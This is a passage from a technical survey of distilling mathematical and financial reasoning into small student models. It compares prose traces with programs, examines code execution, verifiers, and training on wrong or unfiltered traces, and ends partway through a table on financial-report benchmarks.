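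Variable names matter more when a model learns a format only from its prompt. Gao and colleagues tested the same three styles by prompting Codex on grade-school word problems. It solved 71.8% with descriptive names, 69.0% with abstract names and comments, and 59.0% with abstract names alone, which was below the 63.1% it solved when reasoning in prose. A fine-tuned student trains on thousands of programs in its format and apparently learns to keep track of `v1` and `v2` reasonably well.

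Experiments on general training data also suggest that much of the benefit of code does not depend on exact syntax. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* altered 120,000 programming answers in a dozen ways and fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each version. Changes to the structure of the code, such as removing its whitespace, did more harm than changes to its meaning, such as renaming variables. Pseudocode and flowcharts could work as well as real code. Python helped most with reasoning in ordinary language, while Java and Rust helped most with mathematics. These models learned from answers to programming requests rather than solutions to word problems, so the ranking of languages may not apply to distilled traces.

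Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, studied code in pretraining, using a 10-trillion-token corpus. Standalone executable programs improved programming but competed with complex mathematical reasoning. Text mixed with code or mathematics better explained the reasoning gains that other researchers had credited to code. A program with descriptive names or comments also mixes code with text, on a small scale, though pretraining is very different from fine-tuning on a few thousand traces.

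### What happens with many attempts

Jie and colleagues also drew up to 100 solutions per question and chose among them either by majority voting or by reranking. In reranking, a reward model scores every solution, and the final answer comes from the highest-scoring one. They trained this reward model on the student's own solutions to the training questions, labeled by whether the final answer was correct. The table shows the results on GSM8K.

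| Format | 6.7B: one solution | 6.7B: voting | 6.7B: reranking | 30B: one solution | 30B: voting | 30B: reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 41.0 | 50.8 | 59.5 | 57.4 | 69.8 | 75.7 |
| Python, descriptive names | 57.1 | 61.1 | 72.4 | 68.3 | 72.3 | 80.9 |
| Python, abstract names and comments | 56.5 | 58.6 | 69.9 | 68.7 | 70.1 | 78.2 |
| Python, abstract names only | 56.3 | 56.4 | 63.6 | 65.8 | 67.0 | 74.3 |

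For the 30B student, voting cut descriptive Python's lead over prose from 10.9 points to 2.5 and put prose ahead of abstract Python, because the formats differ in how varied their solutions are. Only 58.0% of this student's prose solutions were correct, but 94.3% of the questions had at least one correct solution among the 100. With abstract Python, 65.0% of the solutions were correct, but only 82.6% of the questions had at least one correct solution. Descriptive Python came close to prose on that measure, at 91.0%, and had a higher share of correct solutions than prose. PaD presents a narrow output space as an advantage, but students that keep writing the same program gain little from voting.

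On MathQA, voting instead widened the larger student's gap between descriptive Python and prose, from 0.6 to 7.8 points. A MathQA program calculates a value and looks for it among the five options. If the value is not there, the program returns no answer. The researchers discarded these programs before the vote. About a third of the Wolfram programs with descriptive names returned no answer, compared with 0.5% of the smaller student's prose solutions and 2.3% of the larger one's. A student that writes prose usually picks a letter even when its calculation matches none of the options, so these faulty solutions stay in the vote. Picking a letter anyway helps when there is only one attempt. Prompted directly, gpt-3.5-turbo solved 60.6% of MathQA in prose and 45.5% with descriptive Python.

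Jie and colleagues then divided the 100 solutions among prose, descriptive Wolfram and commented Wolfram. For the 30B students, this combination reached 77.5% on GSM8K with voting and 83.5% with reranking, both higher than any single format. On SVAMP it reached 83.9% with reranking, while descriptive Python alone reached 87.0%. Jie and colleagues still count this as an improvement because they compare the combination with the Wolfram formats, the best of which scored 83.4%.

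### Code as a representation and code as something to run

All of the program students had an interpreter, so the differences between their formats come from representation, the way a trace expresses the solution. Such effects can be large. In another experiment by Gao and colleagues, Codex's GSM8K accuracy fell from 72.0% to 47.8% when the programs in its prompt consisted of a single expression, such as `return 35 - 9`. Writing out the steps evidently helps a model plan even when the interpreter does the arithmetic.

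In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a condition in which the model writes a program and then works out the result itself, to separate the effects of representation and execution on the gap between prose and programs. They prompted existing models rather than training students, so their results concern how models use traces, not what they learn from them.

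The six main models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They attempted 1,113 problems from 40 tasks, such as arithmetic with long numbers, shortest paths and dynamic programming, with three runs per problem.

| Condition | Trace | Who works out the result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Natural language | The model | 17.21% |
| Simulated code | Python | The model | 17.37% |
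| Executed code | The same Python | The interpreter | 48.84% |

The difference between prose and simulated code was 0.15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.61. Running the same programs added 31.47 points. That gain is the balance of two groups:

accuracy(executed) − accuracy(simulated) = P(only execution correct) − P(only simulation correct)

In 33.08% of cases, executing the program gave the correct answer but having the model simulate it did not. The reverse was true in 1.61%. Models thus often failed to follow a correct program and rarely reached the right answer by reasoning around a faulty one.

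For these tasks, the result is strong evidence that most of the benefit of code comes from running it, but weaker evidence that representation makes no difference. In the simulated condition, the model wrote the program, an explanation of it and the answer in one response. It could ignore its code and reason from the question, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, and then the first two conditions would be nearly the same. The tasks also favor execution, since many require dozens of exact steps. On ten of the 40 tasks, including some sorting tasks, accuracy was 0.0% in every condition. Sorting a list takes one line of Python, so those zeros probably come from the required answer format.

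In Gao and colleagues' experiment, Codex did far worse when it had to predict its programs' output than when it reasoned in prose. However, the prompt examples gave the answer immediately after the code, so Codex had no chance to write down intermediate values. Tong and colleagues' models could work through the program in words. A model that has to simulate code seems to need to write out its intermediate steps, just as a model that calculates in prose does.

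The benefit of execution was smaller for newer models. On a sample of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% with prose, 41.4% with simulated code and 54.0% with executed code. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 do not support a conclusion in either direction, because the paper's percentages exclude responses that the researchers could not parse. The reported scores of 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5% suggest a large benefit from the code itself, but they are based on 330, 158 and 138 usable responses, respectively. Counting every missing response as wrong would change the scores to 49.7%, 33.1% and 30.6%, reversing the order.

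### Translating code back into language

Tong and colleagues also make a theoretical argument that code is never the worse representation. They split a trace into a core B, which determines the answer, and surface details U, such as the choice of words. For a linear predictor that puts weights v on the surface details, the expected squared error is

R = R_core + vᵀΣv

where R_core is the same for both formats and the matrix Σ measures how much the surface details vary. They assume that prose has all the surface variation of code plus some more that carries no information. The second term is then at least as large for prose, so code cannot have the higher error. But most of that conclusion is already in the assumption. Jie and colleagues' SVAMP results are a reason to doubt it, because there the descriptive words in a program, which the interpreter ignores, made students more accurate.

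To test the idea on real models, Tong and colleagues had a model translate its programs into prose. They then gave it each question in three forms, which were the question alone, the question with its original prose trace, and the question with the translated trace. If prose contained useful reasoning that code lacked, the translated trace should help less than the original. In the main text, they report no significant difference between the two kinds of trace.

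The more detailed results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are less favorable to code. It answered 39.0% of the questions correctly without a trace, 56.5% with its original prose and 52.0% with translated code. In a smaller test that varied the number of examples in the translation prompt, original prose scored 55.7% and translated code between 42.4% and 50.0%. Translated traces helped in every case, so the programs contained useful information, but they always scored below the original prose, by 4.5 to 13.3 points. Better translation prompts narrowed the gap, so at least part of it comes from the translation rather than the code.

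### An experiment that would separate the causes in distillation

A student has to learn to write its traces, which can be easier in one format than another even if both contain the same information. Separating representation from execution therefore takes four students with the same base model, teacher and questions:

| Training traces | The student calculates | A tool calculates |
|---|---|---|
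| CoT | Ordinary CoT student | CoT student with a calculator |
| PoT | PoT student that predicts its program's output | Ordinary PoT student |

Only the representation changes within a column, and only the source of the calculations changes within a row. Keeping only questions for which the teacher produced a correct trace in both formats would prevent the filters from giving one student more data. The tool column would still not be perfectly matched, because a calculator can't run a loop or solve an equation. Using word problems that need only arithmetic would avoid most of this problem.

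No study appears to have trained all four students, but several have trained two of them. The best-documented effect is that of giving CoT students a calculator. Magister and colleagues applied one after the student had finished writing. Besides the large gain on GSM8K, this raised T5 XXL's accuracy on two other sets of elementary word problems, from 42.1% to 60.7% on ASDiv and from 70.4% to 88.2% on MAWPS.

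Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Calc-X and Calcformers*, trained students to call a calculator while they write. The student puts an expression between two tags, the program that runs the model inserts the result, and the student continues. They converted more than 300,000 solutions from existing datasets to this format, without a teacher model, and trained otherwise identical students on the original solutions for comparison. The calculator raised T5-Large from 17.0% to 34.2% on GSM8K and the 3-billion-parameter T5 XL from 19.2% to 39.6%. It made almost no difference to either T5 student on AQuA, where the training solutions contained few calculator calls.

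A calculator roughly doubled T5-Large's accuracy on GSM8K, and so did the switch from prose to programs in Mixed Distillation. The similar ratios suggest that execution could account for most of the advantage of programs on GSM8K in a student this weak at arithmetic, although the two studies used different data and the Mixed Distillation scores come from voting. The ratios differ more on ASDiv, where the calculator multiplied the score by 1.9 and programs multiplied it by 3.1, so representation could explain more of the gain there. Neither ratio applies to Galactica, since larger models make fewer arithmetic errors and a calculator helps them less.

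The student that predicts its own program's output is the rarest of the four. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) shows how to produce training data for this kind of student. The researchers ran programs and recorded how each variable changed. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then turned these records into step-by-step explanations, and the researchers discarded those that ended in the wrong output. This gave about 80 million explanations for ordinary Python functions. The researchers wanted to improve coding models, but the same procedure could add correct intermediate values to every program in a distillation set.

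Weir, Khalifa and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reason via Program Generation, Emulation, and Search*, came closest to comparing the two students that work without a tool. They had GPT-4 convert 52,000 general instructions and answers into Python programs with their intermediate and final results. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters to write a program and then produce its results without an interpreter. They also trained a comparison model on the same data, with each program replaced by a plan in plain language. The two did about equally well on sentiment, emotion, grammar and word sorting, but the model trained on plans did much worse on SVAMP, coin flips and adding large numbers.

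Unlike Tong and colleagues' results, these suggest that code can help a trained student even when nothing runs it. But the plan described a general procedure instead of working through the numbers in one question, as a CoT trace does. The programs also included the plan as comments, so the program model trained on both formats. At test time, the researchers searched for one program or plan that worked well on a whole dataset and applied it to every question, which may favor code with clearly defined inputs. The program model also sometimes reached correct answers by luck. In one coin-flip example, it recorded the coin as heads after every flip and still gave the right final state.

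Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the translation test to a trained student in *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces*. GPT-4.1 mini solved competition problems with a set of algebra tools, and the researchers kept the 11,600 solutions with correct answers. The same model then worked out each tool's result in prose, checked it against the tool's output and rewrote the whole solution without mentioning tools. If it could not reproduce a result after several attempts, the original tool call went into the rewriting step without an explanation.

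The student was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. After training, its accuracy without tools rose from 41.2% to 43.1% on a set of olympiad problems and from 7.8% to 10.0% on AIME, a gain of less than one problem on a 30-problem contest. Its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.2% on a 500-problem sample of MATH and from 95.5% to 91.1% on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to needlessly elaborate solutions. In one GSM8K example, the student set up a system of equations for a problem that needed only a few additions. Fine-tuning of any kind could also have caused the losses, since Kajitsuka and colleagues found that further training often lowers the scores of Qwen students like this one. Training a second student on GPT-4.1 mini's ordinary prose solutions to the same problems would show which part of the change came from the tools.

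## Training on unchecked and on wrong traces

Most of the students so far learned from questions with known answers, so researchers could discard traces that reached wrong ones. A teacher can also generate new questions, which provides almost unlimited training data but no known answers to check it against. In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) used gpt-3.5-turbo to generate 12.3 million grade-school problems with Python solutions, about 1,600 for every question in the GSM8K training set. This cost around $3,600 at OpenAI's prices.

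### Twelve million programs without an answer key

Most of the data came from requests that gave the teacher one GSM8K training question and asked for ten similar problems, each with a program that solved it step by step. For the rest, the teacher wrote the questions first, then wrote the programs in response to a second request. About a third of the problems contain irrelevant information because they were based on GSM-IC, a version of GSM8K with such information added.

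Liu and colleagues removed problems that were too short or had no numbers, and programs that did not run. They could not remove programs that ran but returned a wrong number. The two-trains program in PaD's prompt, which returns 460 miles instead of 230, would have passed these filters. Liu and colleagues give no error rate for their data. The teacher solves 77.4% of GSM8K's test problems with code, and if it did equally well on the problems it invented, about 2.8 million of the programs would be wrong. This is a rough estimate because the invented problems may be easier than GSM8K's or may make less sense.

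When there is no answer key, a common substitute is to have the teacher solve each question several times and keep only the questions on which its answers agree. Liu and colleagues rejected this method because gpt-3.5-turbo gave consistent answers only on easy problems. An early 350M student solved about 50% of GSM8K but more than 87% of the synthetic questions with consistent answers, so the filter would mostly have kept problems the student could already solve.

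The students were versions of Microsoft's Phi-1.5 with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Training raised the largest from 44.6% to 68.2% on GSM8K, and the 125M student reached 63.1%. A 125M model trained from random weights reached 53.1%. PaD's 770M student scored 44.9% after training on about 45,900 programs that all returned the right answer. This suggests that a very large supply of new questions can outweigh many errors in the solutions, although the models and the number of questions differ too much for the comparison to be a test of filtering. Going from one third of the data to two thirds added about ten points, but the last third added little.

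### A second model that picks the program

Liu and colleagues got the rest of their accuracy from a verifier, a second model that scores programs much as Jie and colleagues' reward model does. Its training set contained 48 of the student's own programs for each of the 7,473 GSM8K training questions, each labeled by whether it returned the known answer. They used GSM8K's answers in training only for these labels. The verifier started as a copy of the student with an added output for the score, and they trained it to predict the label at every token of the program. At test time, the student writes 48 programs, and the answer comes from the one with the highest score at its last token.

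The table shows GSM8K accuracy for each combination of student and verifier.

| Student | No verifier, one program | 125M verifier | 350M verifier | 1.3B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 63.1 | 68.9 | 67.3 | 76.1 |
| 350M | 65.9 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 79.2 |
| 1.3B | 68.2 | 71.7 | 78.3 | 81.5 |

The verifier added 13.3 points to the largest student's score, and the verifier's size mattered more than the student's. A 125M student with a 1.3B verifier scored 76.1%, while a 1.3B student with a 125M verifier scored 71.7%. Better selection had plenty of room to raise scores, because an earlier, weaker version of the 1.3B student wrote at least one correct program in 32 attempts for 94% of the questions. Majority voting did not help much, but training the verifier on more varied programs, taken from three stages of the student's training instead of one, raised the final score from 78.9% to 81.5%.

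The paper compares the pair's 81.5% with the teacher's 77.4%, but the student had 48 attempts per question and the teacher had one. The verifier also learned from GSM8K's own answers. The student is the part distilled from the teacher, and on its own it scored nine points below the teacher. The result is still useful to someone who wants a cheap system. It also shows that a few thousand known answers, though too few to check millions of invented problems, can be used to train a model that checks the student's work.

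Because its training labels depend only on the final result, the verifier can learn to accept programs that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. It may also rely partly on patterns specific to the student whose programs it was trained on. For one correct program about how far a car can drive on a tank of gas, its final score was right but its scores partway through made little sense. Still, a 350M verifier trained on the 350M student's programs raised the 1.3B student's accuracy to 78.1%, so much of what it learned also applies to the larger student's programs.

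GPT-3.5 may have seen GSM8K's test questions during its own training and repeated them. After removing numbers and punctuation, Liu and colleagues found that 22 of the 11 million distinct questions shared a run of 13 words with the test set, and about 38,000 shared a run of eight. This check cannot detect paraphrases. On SVAMP, which is further from the training data, the largest pair scored 75.6%, and the 350M student with the 1.3B verifier scored 79.0%. Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026) still use TinyGSM as a testbed in *SwaFlow*, fine-tuning on it and testing on GSM8K to study language models that generate text by gradually removing noise.

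### Training only on wrong answers

Most of TinyGSM's programs are probably correct, so its students could learn mainly from correct examples. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested training without a correct majority. They sampled 16 prose solutions from Qwen3-4B for each of 3,000 questions in DAPO-Math-17K, a collection of mathematics problems. An automatic checker sorted these into 22,222 traces with correct final answers and 25,778 with incorrect ones. The researchers then trained one copy of each student on the correct traces and another on the incorrect traces.

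The table shows average single-attempt accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, followed by the average share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts.

| Student | One attempt: untrained | One attempt: correct traces | One attempt: incorrect traces | 16 attempts: untrained | 16 attempts: correct traces | 16 attempts: incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 50.5 | 57.5 | 56.1 |
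| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 62.8 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 56.3 | 68.1 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 49.3 | 60.7 | 59.8 |

Students trained only on traces with wrong final answers gained almost as much as those trained only on traces with correct ones. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different loss, which sums −p over the tokens instead of −log p and so gives less weight to tokens to which the student assigns low probability. Across both losses, incorrect traces produced 94.7% of the gain from correct traces. Correct traces did better in seven of the eight comparisons, and by 0.9 points on average over all eight, so filtering by answer brought a small benefit.

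In several controls, students again scored about as well after training on incorrect traces as on correct ones. With Gemma3-12B as the teacher, the two Qwen3 students scored 22.8% and 38.5% after training on correct traces, and 22.2% and 38.4% after training on incorrect ones. With much longer traces from Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode, the 1.7B student scored 20.9% after correct traces and 20.4% after incorrect ones, and the 4B student scored 46.5% and 44.4%. Training on science questions gave similar results, as did tests of general knowledge, science and programming.

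Yu and colleagues explain this with their Behavioral Hypothesis, which holds that the student already has most of the facts it needs and mainly learns how to carry out a long solution, such as splitting a problem into parts and following each part through. One of their examples asks for the product 8/4 · 12/8 · 16/12 · … · 2008/2004. Almost everything cancels, which leaves 2008/4 = 502. The incorrect trace still shows the student a sound method. It identifies the pattern, writes out the fractions and cancels them properly, but it makes one mistake, numbering the first fraction 2 instead of 1, and ends with 503/2.

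Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, training Qwen3-4B-Base on incorrect traces raised its accuracy on those same training questions by 21.5 points, compared with 23.3 for correct traces, so the model had not simply memorized the wrong answers. In the second, 8B and 14B students trained only on questions they had already solved in at least seven of eight attempts did about as well as students trained on 3,000 random questions.

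The columns for 16 attempts also support this. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 6.9% of the questions on a single attempt and 50.5% within 16. Training nearly quadrupled the single-attempt rate but added only six or seven points to the 16-attempt rate. The student could already reach many of the answers, and training on either kind of trace made it do so more reliably. PaD's CodeT5 students started with far less ability, so wrong traces may not help them as much.

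Yu and colleagues did not balance the correct and incorrect traces by question, so hard questions supply more of the incorrect traces and easy ones more of the correct traces. The incorrect set is also 16% larger. Both differences could favor the incorrect traces. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of the incorrect traces are nearly correct, because a competent teacher generated them, and that their conclusions apply more to local errors than to reasoning that fails completely.

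Incorrect traces may be most useful when correct ones are scarce. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4% when trained on only 512 correct traces and 26.4% when 2,560 incorrect ones were added. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew. Because the larger set also meant more training, the result shows only that adding incorrect traces was better than adding none.

### A flaw that correct answers hide

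A trace with the right answer can also teach a harmful habit. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student on 18,388 patient histories. The teacher, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, received each history with the correct diagnosis and had to write reasoning that led to it. Magister and colleagues had given their teacher the answers for the same reason, to get more usable traces.

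The teacher was supposed to give the diagnosis only at the end, but its reasoning often contained a phrase such as "the ground truth is" followed by the disease. The student learned to write this too, and produced the phrase in 33.9% of 2,000 test cases in which it was given only the history. It named the wrong disease in 89.1% of those cases and usually repeated that disease as its final diagnosis.

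Filtering by answer would not have helped, because the diagnoses in the training data were all correct. Singh and colleagues instead used a text search to delete every occurrence of the phrase, leaving the rest of each trace unchanged. A second student, trained on the edited traces, wrote the phrase in only three test cases. Its accuracy was 19.6%, compared with 17.2% for the first student and 15.5% for the teacher working without the diagnosis. The next table divides the test cases by what the first student wrote and converts the paper's percentages into numbers of correct diagnoses.

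| First student's reasoning | Cases | Correct, original traces | Correct, edited traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such phrase | 1,322 | 271 | 290 |
| Phrase with the right disease | 74 | 57 | 37 |
| Phrase with the wrong disease | 604 | 16 | 64 |

The first student's accuracy was 20.5% without the phrase and 2.6% when the phrase named the wrong disease. Much of that 18-point difference arose because the wrong-disease cases were harder, since the second student also did worse on them. With the edited traces, there were 48 more correct diagnoses among the wrong-disease cases and 20 fewer among the 74 cases where the first student had happened to name the right disease. Singh and colleagues caution that those 74 cases may simply have been easy.

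The net gain of 2.4 points is statistically significant for these two students, but the researchers trained only one of each kind. Searching for the training case with the most similar wording gave the right diagnosis 39% of the time, twice as often as the better student, so the task may depend more on recognizing distinctive terms than on reasoning. The evidence that a student readily copies a recurring phrase is much stronger than the evidence that its medical reasoning improves.

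Programs could have a similar flaw. A teacher that already had the answer to the pens problem could write `answer = 369` and print it without doing the multiplication. The program would pass both filters, though rerunning it with different numbers would expose the flaw.

### Checking the steps and fitting the student

Lei and colleagues filter traces first by answer and then with a judge model. They measured the effect of both filters on two 7-billion-parameter students, Mistral and Gemma. Their teacher, Gemini 1.5 Pro, solved each question in several styles, including ordinary CoT and Python-like pseudocode that nobody ran. Without the filters, Mistral's average over three benchmarks fell from 69.8% to 66.0% and Gemma's from 69.6% to 56.1%.

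The researchers removed both filters at once, so these figures don't isolate the judge's effect. Some or all of the gain may come from discarding wrong answers. Gemma's average also depends heavily on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, where the unfiltered student scored 31.1%. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33%, and Gemma scored 37.9% before any training, so that training run seems to have failed. On the other two benchmarks, the filters added about ten points for Gemma and four for Mistral.

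A valid trace can still be poor training data for a particular student. *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows this with questions that require combining facts from several supplied passages. The student, Qwen3-8B, wrote four draft solutions per question. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, revised the drafts with correct answers and used the correct answer to repair the others. The researchers then showed each candidate to an untrained copy of the student and kept the one that led it to assign the correct answer the highest probability. They trained the students on MuSiQue and used 2WikiMultiHopQA as an out-of-domain test.

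| Training target | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.2 | 51.6 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 |
| Student's own correct traces, unselected | 42.6 | 52.1 |
| Selected drafts | 55.2 | 57.7 |
| Selected drafts, revisions and repairs | 58.4 | 68.6 |
| New traces written without the draft | 55.4 | 48.3 |

On MuSiQue, a student trained on traces that passed an answer filter scored 13.6 points lower than one trained on answers alone. Selecting among drafts recovered nearly all of that difference, and revision and repair helped most on the out-of-domain test. The full method beat answer-only training by almost 21 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA but by only 2.2 points on MuSiQue, a small margin for a test of 1,000 questions.

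Selecting traces by how strongly they suggest the answer risks favoring traces that merely state it, so Li and colleagues do not treat a high score as proof of sound steps. They also found that two rewriting models with nearly the same rate of successful repairs, 61.8% and 62.2%, produced students that scored 68.6% and 62.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Recovering the right answer is evidently a poor measure of how useful a trace is for training.

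Zhu and colleagues, whose failure-profiling method aims at corrections that the student can reproduce, use a different score. (They are not the PaD, ETD or *Rationales* groups.) The student first attempts each question five times. DeepSeek-V3.2, the teacher, receives one wrong attempt and writes five corrections, with a prompt that depends on how the student fails. If the student keeps giving the same wrong answer, for example, the teacher attacks that misconception from several angles. If its wrong answers vary, the teacher supplies a complete method. The researchers discard corrections with a wrong final answer and score the others by

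score = (1/|W|) Σᵢ log p_S(cᵢ | q, p, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

where q is the question, p is the part of the student's attempt that was still correct, and the cᵢ are the tokens of the correction. W covers the first eight sentences after the student's mistake. If the student gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.5, the score is −0.69, and at 0.25 it is −1.39, so the first correction wins. Later sentences do not count, since almost any correction is easy to continue once the mistake is behind it.

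Each student in the table was trained on one trace per question, and its score is the average over GSM8K, MATH and three other sets of word problems.

| Training trace | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own correct solution | 75.9 | 78.1 |
| Random correct correction | 76.6 | 79.0 |
| Highest-scoring correct correction | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Highest-scoring correction, one prompt for all errors | 72.9 | not run |

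Choosing corrections by score instead of at random added 2.4 points for one student and 1.0 for the other. These are single runs, but scores varied by only 0.3 to 0.4 points when training was repeated on a larger version of the data. How the teacher wrote the corrections mattered more. When every error got the same minimal-correction prompt, Llama did worse trained on the highest-scoring corrections than on the teacher's own solutions.

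This method also uses wrong traces more cautiously than Yu and colleagues did. In 90% of the examples, the student's input includes the wrong attempt, and the target is the correction. The loss covers only the target, so the student isn't trained to write the mistake.

### When a filter matters

None of these studies trained students only on short programs with wrong answers. Whether such programs would teach as much as Yu and colleagues' incorrect traces is therefore a matter of inference, but a simple calculation suggests that they would not. Suppose a trace has n steps, each step is right with probability a, errors are independent, and any error spoils the answer. Among traces with wrong answers, the share of steps that are still right is

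(a − aⁿ) / (1 − aⁿ)

With a = 0.95 and 30 steps, this share is 94%, almost as high as in all traces. With two steps, it is 49%, and with a single step, as in the program that adds bags to apples, it is zero. A long wrong trace thus mostly demonstrates correct steps, while a short wrong program may teach mainly the mistake. Real errors are not independent, and a misreading at the start can make every later step wrong, so the calculation gives only the direction of the difference.

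Wrong programs would still show a student how to name variables, write valid Python and return a result. They might help a student that already plans well but has never used this format, though probably not one that has yet to learn when to multiply. A researcher could test this with the programs that ETD's filter discarded, about a quarter of the total, by training one student on those that run and another on the same number of correct programs for the same questions, then counting how often each student chooses the right operations.

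How errors are distributed may matter as much as how many there are. Suppose that for some type of problem, 77 of every 100 programs correctly multiply and 23 wrongly add. A student that matches these proportions gives multiplication a probability of 0.77, so it multiplies every time if it always writes its most probable token. This could be why TinyGSM's students did well without an answer key. But when a teacher makes the same mistake repeatedly, that mistake becomes the most probable output. The ground-truth phrase in the medical traces was such an error, and it was frequent enough for the student to adopt it.

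Filtering therefore matters most when traces are short, the teacher repeats the same flaw, and the student still has to learn the operations themselves. It matters less for a capable student that needs practice sustaining long solutions. If an answer key exists, there is little reason not to filter with it, since correct traces were usually slightly better even in Yu and colleagues' experiments. The main drawback is that any filter that depends on the teacher's success removes hard questions first. When only 512 correct traces were available, keeping the failed traces was better than discarding them, and recovering correct traces for the questions the teacher failed would probably be better still.

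## Programs for questions about financial tables

A student trained on its teacher's successes can sometimes solve questions that the teacher failed, and its correct solutions can then be added to the training data. Dong, Zhao and Chen (July 2026) tried this with questions about company reports in *Gold-Guided Programmatic Distillation for Financial Reasoning over Hybrid Tables and Text*. Like PaD, their method trains the student on programs that return the known answer. They did not train a student on prose for comparison, so evidence about which format works better has to come from other financial studies.

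### A question that needs a table, a sentence and a unit

Each question in the dataset, TAT-QA, comes with a table and some paragraphs from a financial report. Suppose a report contains this table:

| In thousands of dollars | 2019 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Product revenue | 48,200 | 45,000 |
| Service revenue | 12,600 | 11,900 |

Below it is the sentence "Service revenue for 2019 includes $1.4 million from a contract that ended in December." How much service revenue did the company have in 2019 without that contract? The student has to find one figure in the table and the other in the sentence, convert them to the same unit, and answer 11,200 with the scale label "thousand". A program could be:

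```python
import json
service_revenue = 12600
ended_contract = 1400
ans = service_revenue - ended_contract
print(json.dumps({"ans": str(ans), "scale": "thousand"}))
```

If the student wrote 1.4 instead of 1400, the program would still run but return 12598.6. Python does only the subtraction, so accuracy depends more on careful reading here than in GSM8K. The main score, exact match, requires both the right answer and the right scale.

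For about half of the questions, TAT-QA also includes a derivation, the calculation that a human expert used. Here it would be 12,600 − 1,400. Dong and colleagues kept only the questions with derivations, leaving 6,603 for training, 834 for development and 831 for testing.

### Hints for the teacher and second attempts by the student

The teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, receives the table, text, question and derivation. The prompt instructs it to take all numbers from the report and to use the derivation only as a hint about the steps. Of the 6,603 programs, 5,190 passed, meaning they ran and printed the correct answer and scale. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trains on these programs without the derivations, which are not available at test time.

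In the second round, the student sampled five programs for each of the 1,413 questions that the teacher had failed, and found a passing program for 979 of them (69%). Dong and colleagues added these programs to the original ones and trained the student again.

| Model | Exact match on the test set |
|---|---|
| Student, untrained | 46.33 |
| Teacher, without derivations | 69.55 |
| Teacher, with derivations | 78.46 |
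| Student after round one | 84.72 |
| Student after round two | 87.00 |

The teacher still failed about a fifth of the questions, even with the right formula in its prompt and Python to do the arithmetic. Many of these failures probably came from the dataset's conventions rather than faulty reasoning. For example, if revenue rises from 10,353 to 11,386, the derivation (11,386 − 10,353) / 10,353 gives about 0.0998 in Python, but the expected answer is 9.98 with the scale "percent". The student was trained on thousands of examples that followed these conventions, which helps explain how it outperformed a model ten times its size.

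The errors support this explanation. Training reduced the student's errors from 445 to 108. Errors in the answer alone fell from 224 to 54, errors in the scale alone from 122 to 22, and cases with both wrong or no usable output from 99 to 32. About half of the improvement came from the last two groups. A student trained on prose could also have learned to label its answers correctly, so not all of the 41-point gain can be attributed to the use of programs.

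The second round's contribution is less certain. It raised the score by 19 questions, or by eight in a version that trained fewer of the added weights and recovered 781 questions. The student also seems to have trained on the original programs again, and Dong and colleagues did not test a second round without the recovered programs.

### Right answers from wrong programs

Allowing five attempts to match a known answer also makes it more likely that the training set will include false-positive programs, which reach the right answer through wrong steps. One TAT-QA question is about the average inflation rate in 2019, which is derived as (2.9 + 2.9) / 2. A program that returns the first figure, or the larger one, passes the filter without calculating an average. Another question is about which year had the higher value of finished products. If the table covers two years, five random guesses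 have a 97% chance of including the right one.

Most of the questions are arithmetic, where a wrong program rarely produces the right answer by chance, so false positives are probably a minority of the 979 recovered programs. Dong and colleagues do not report the number of false positives.

The kind of hint matters too. In *CoReTab*, Nguyen and Okatani (2026) give their teacher the final answer instead of a derivation, and the teacher writes both an explanation and a program. They keep the pair if the program prints the right answer, so a program that just prints the hint would pass. Their 7B student reads tables as images and scored 82.60% on TAT-QA. They compared it with students trained mostly on short answers, so this result doesn't separate the effect of programs from that of prose either.

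### The nearest model trained on text

The closest comparison is with TAT-LLM, which scored 82.67% on Dong and colleagues' test questions. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained it to write its solution as a table of steps, in which it extracts the relevant figures, writes an equation and then states the result. TAT-LLM is close to a CoT student with a calculator, because a separate program, the external executor, recalculates the equation and replaces the model's answer.

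The calculator makes a large difference here, as it did on word problems. In this table, the two scores in each pair come from the same trained model, tested on the full datasets. FinQA is another set of questions about financial reports, and its questions generally need more calculation steps.

| TAT-LLM size | FinQA, model calculates | FinQA, executor calculates | TAT-QA, model calculates | TAT-QA, executor calculates |
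|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 48.47 | 65.13 | 58.69 | 76.49 |
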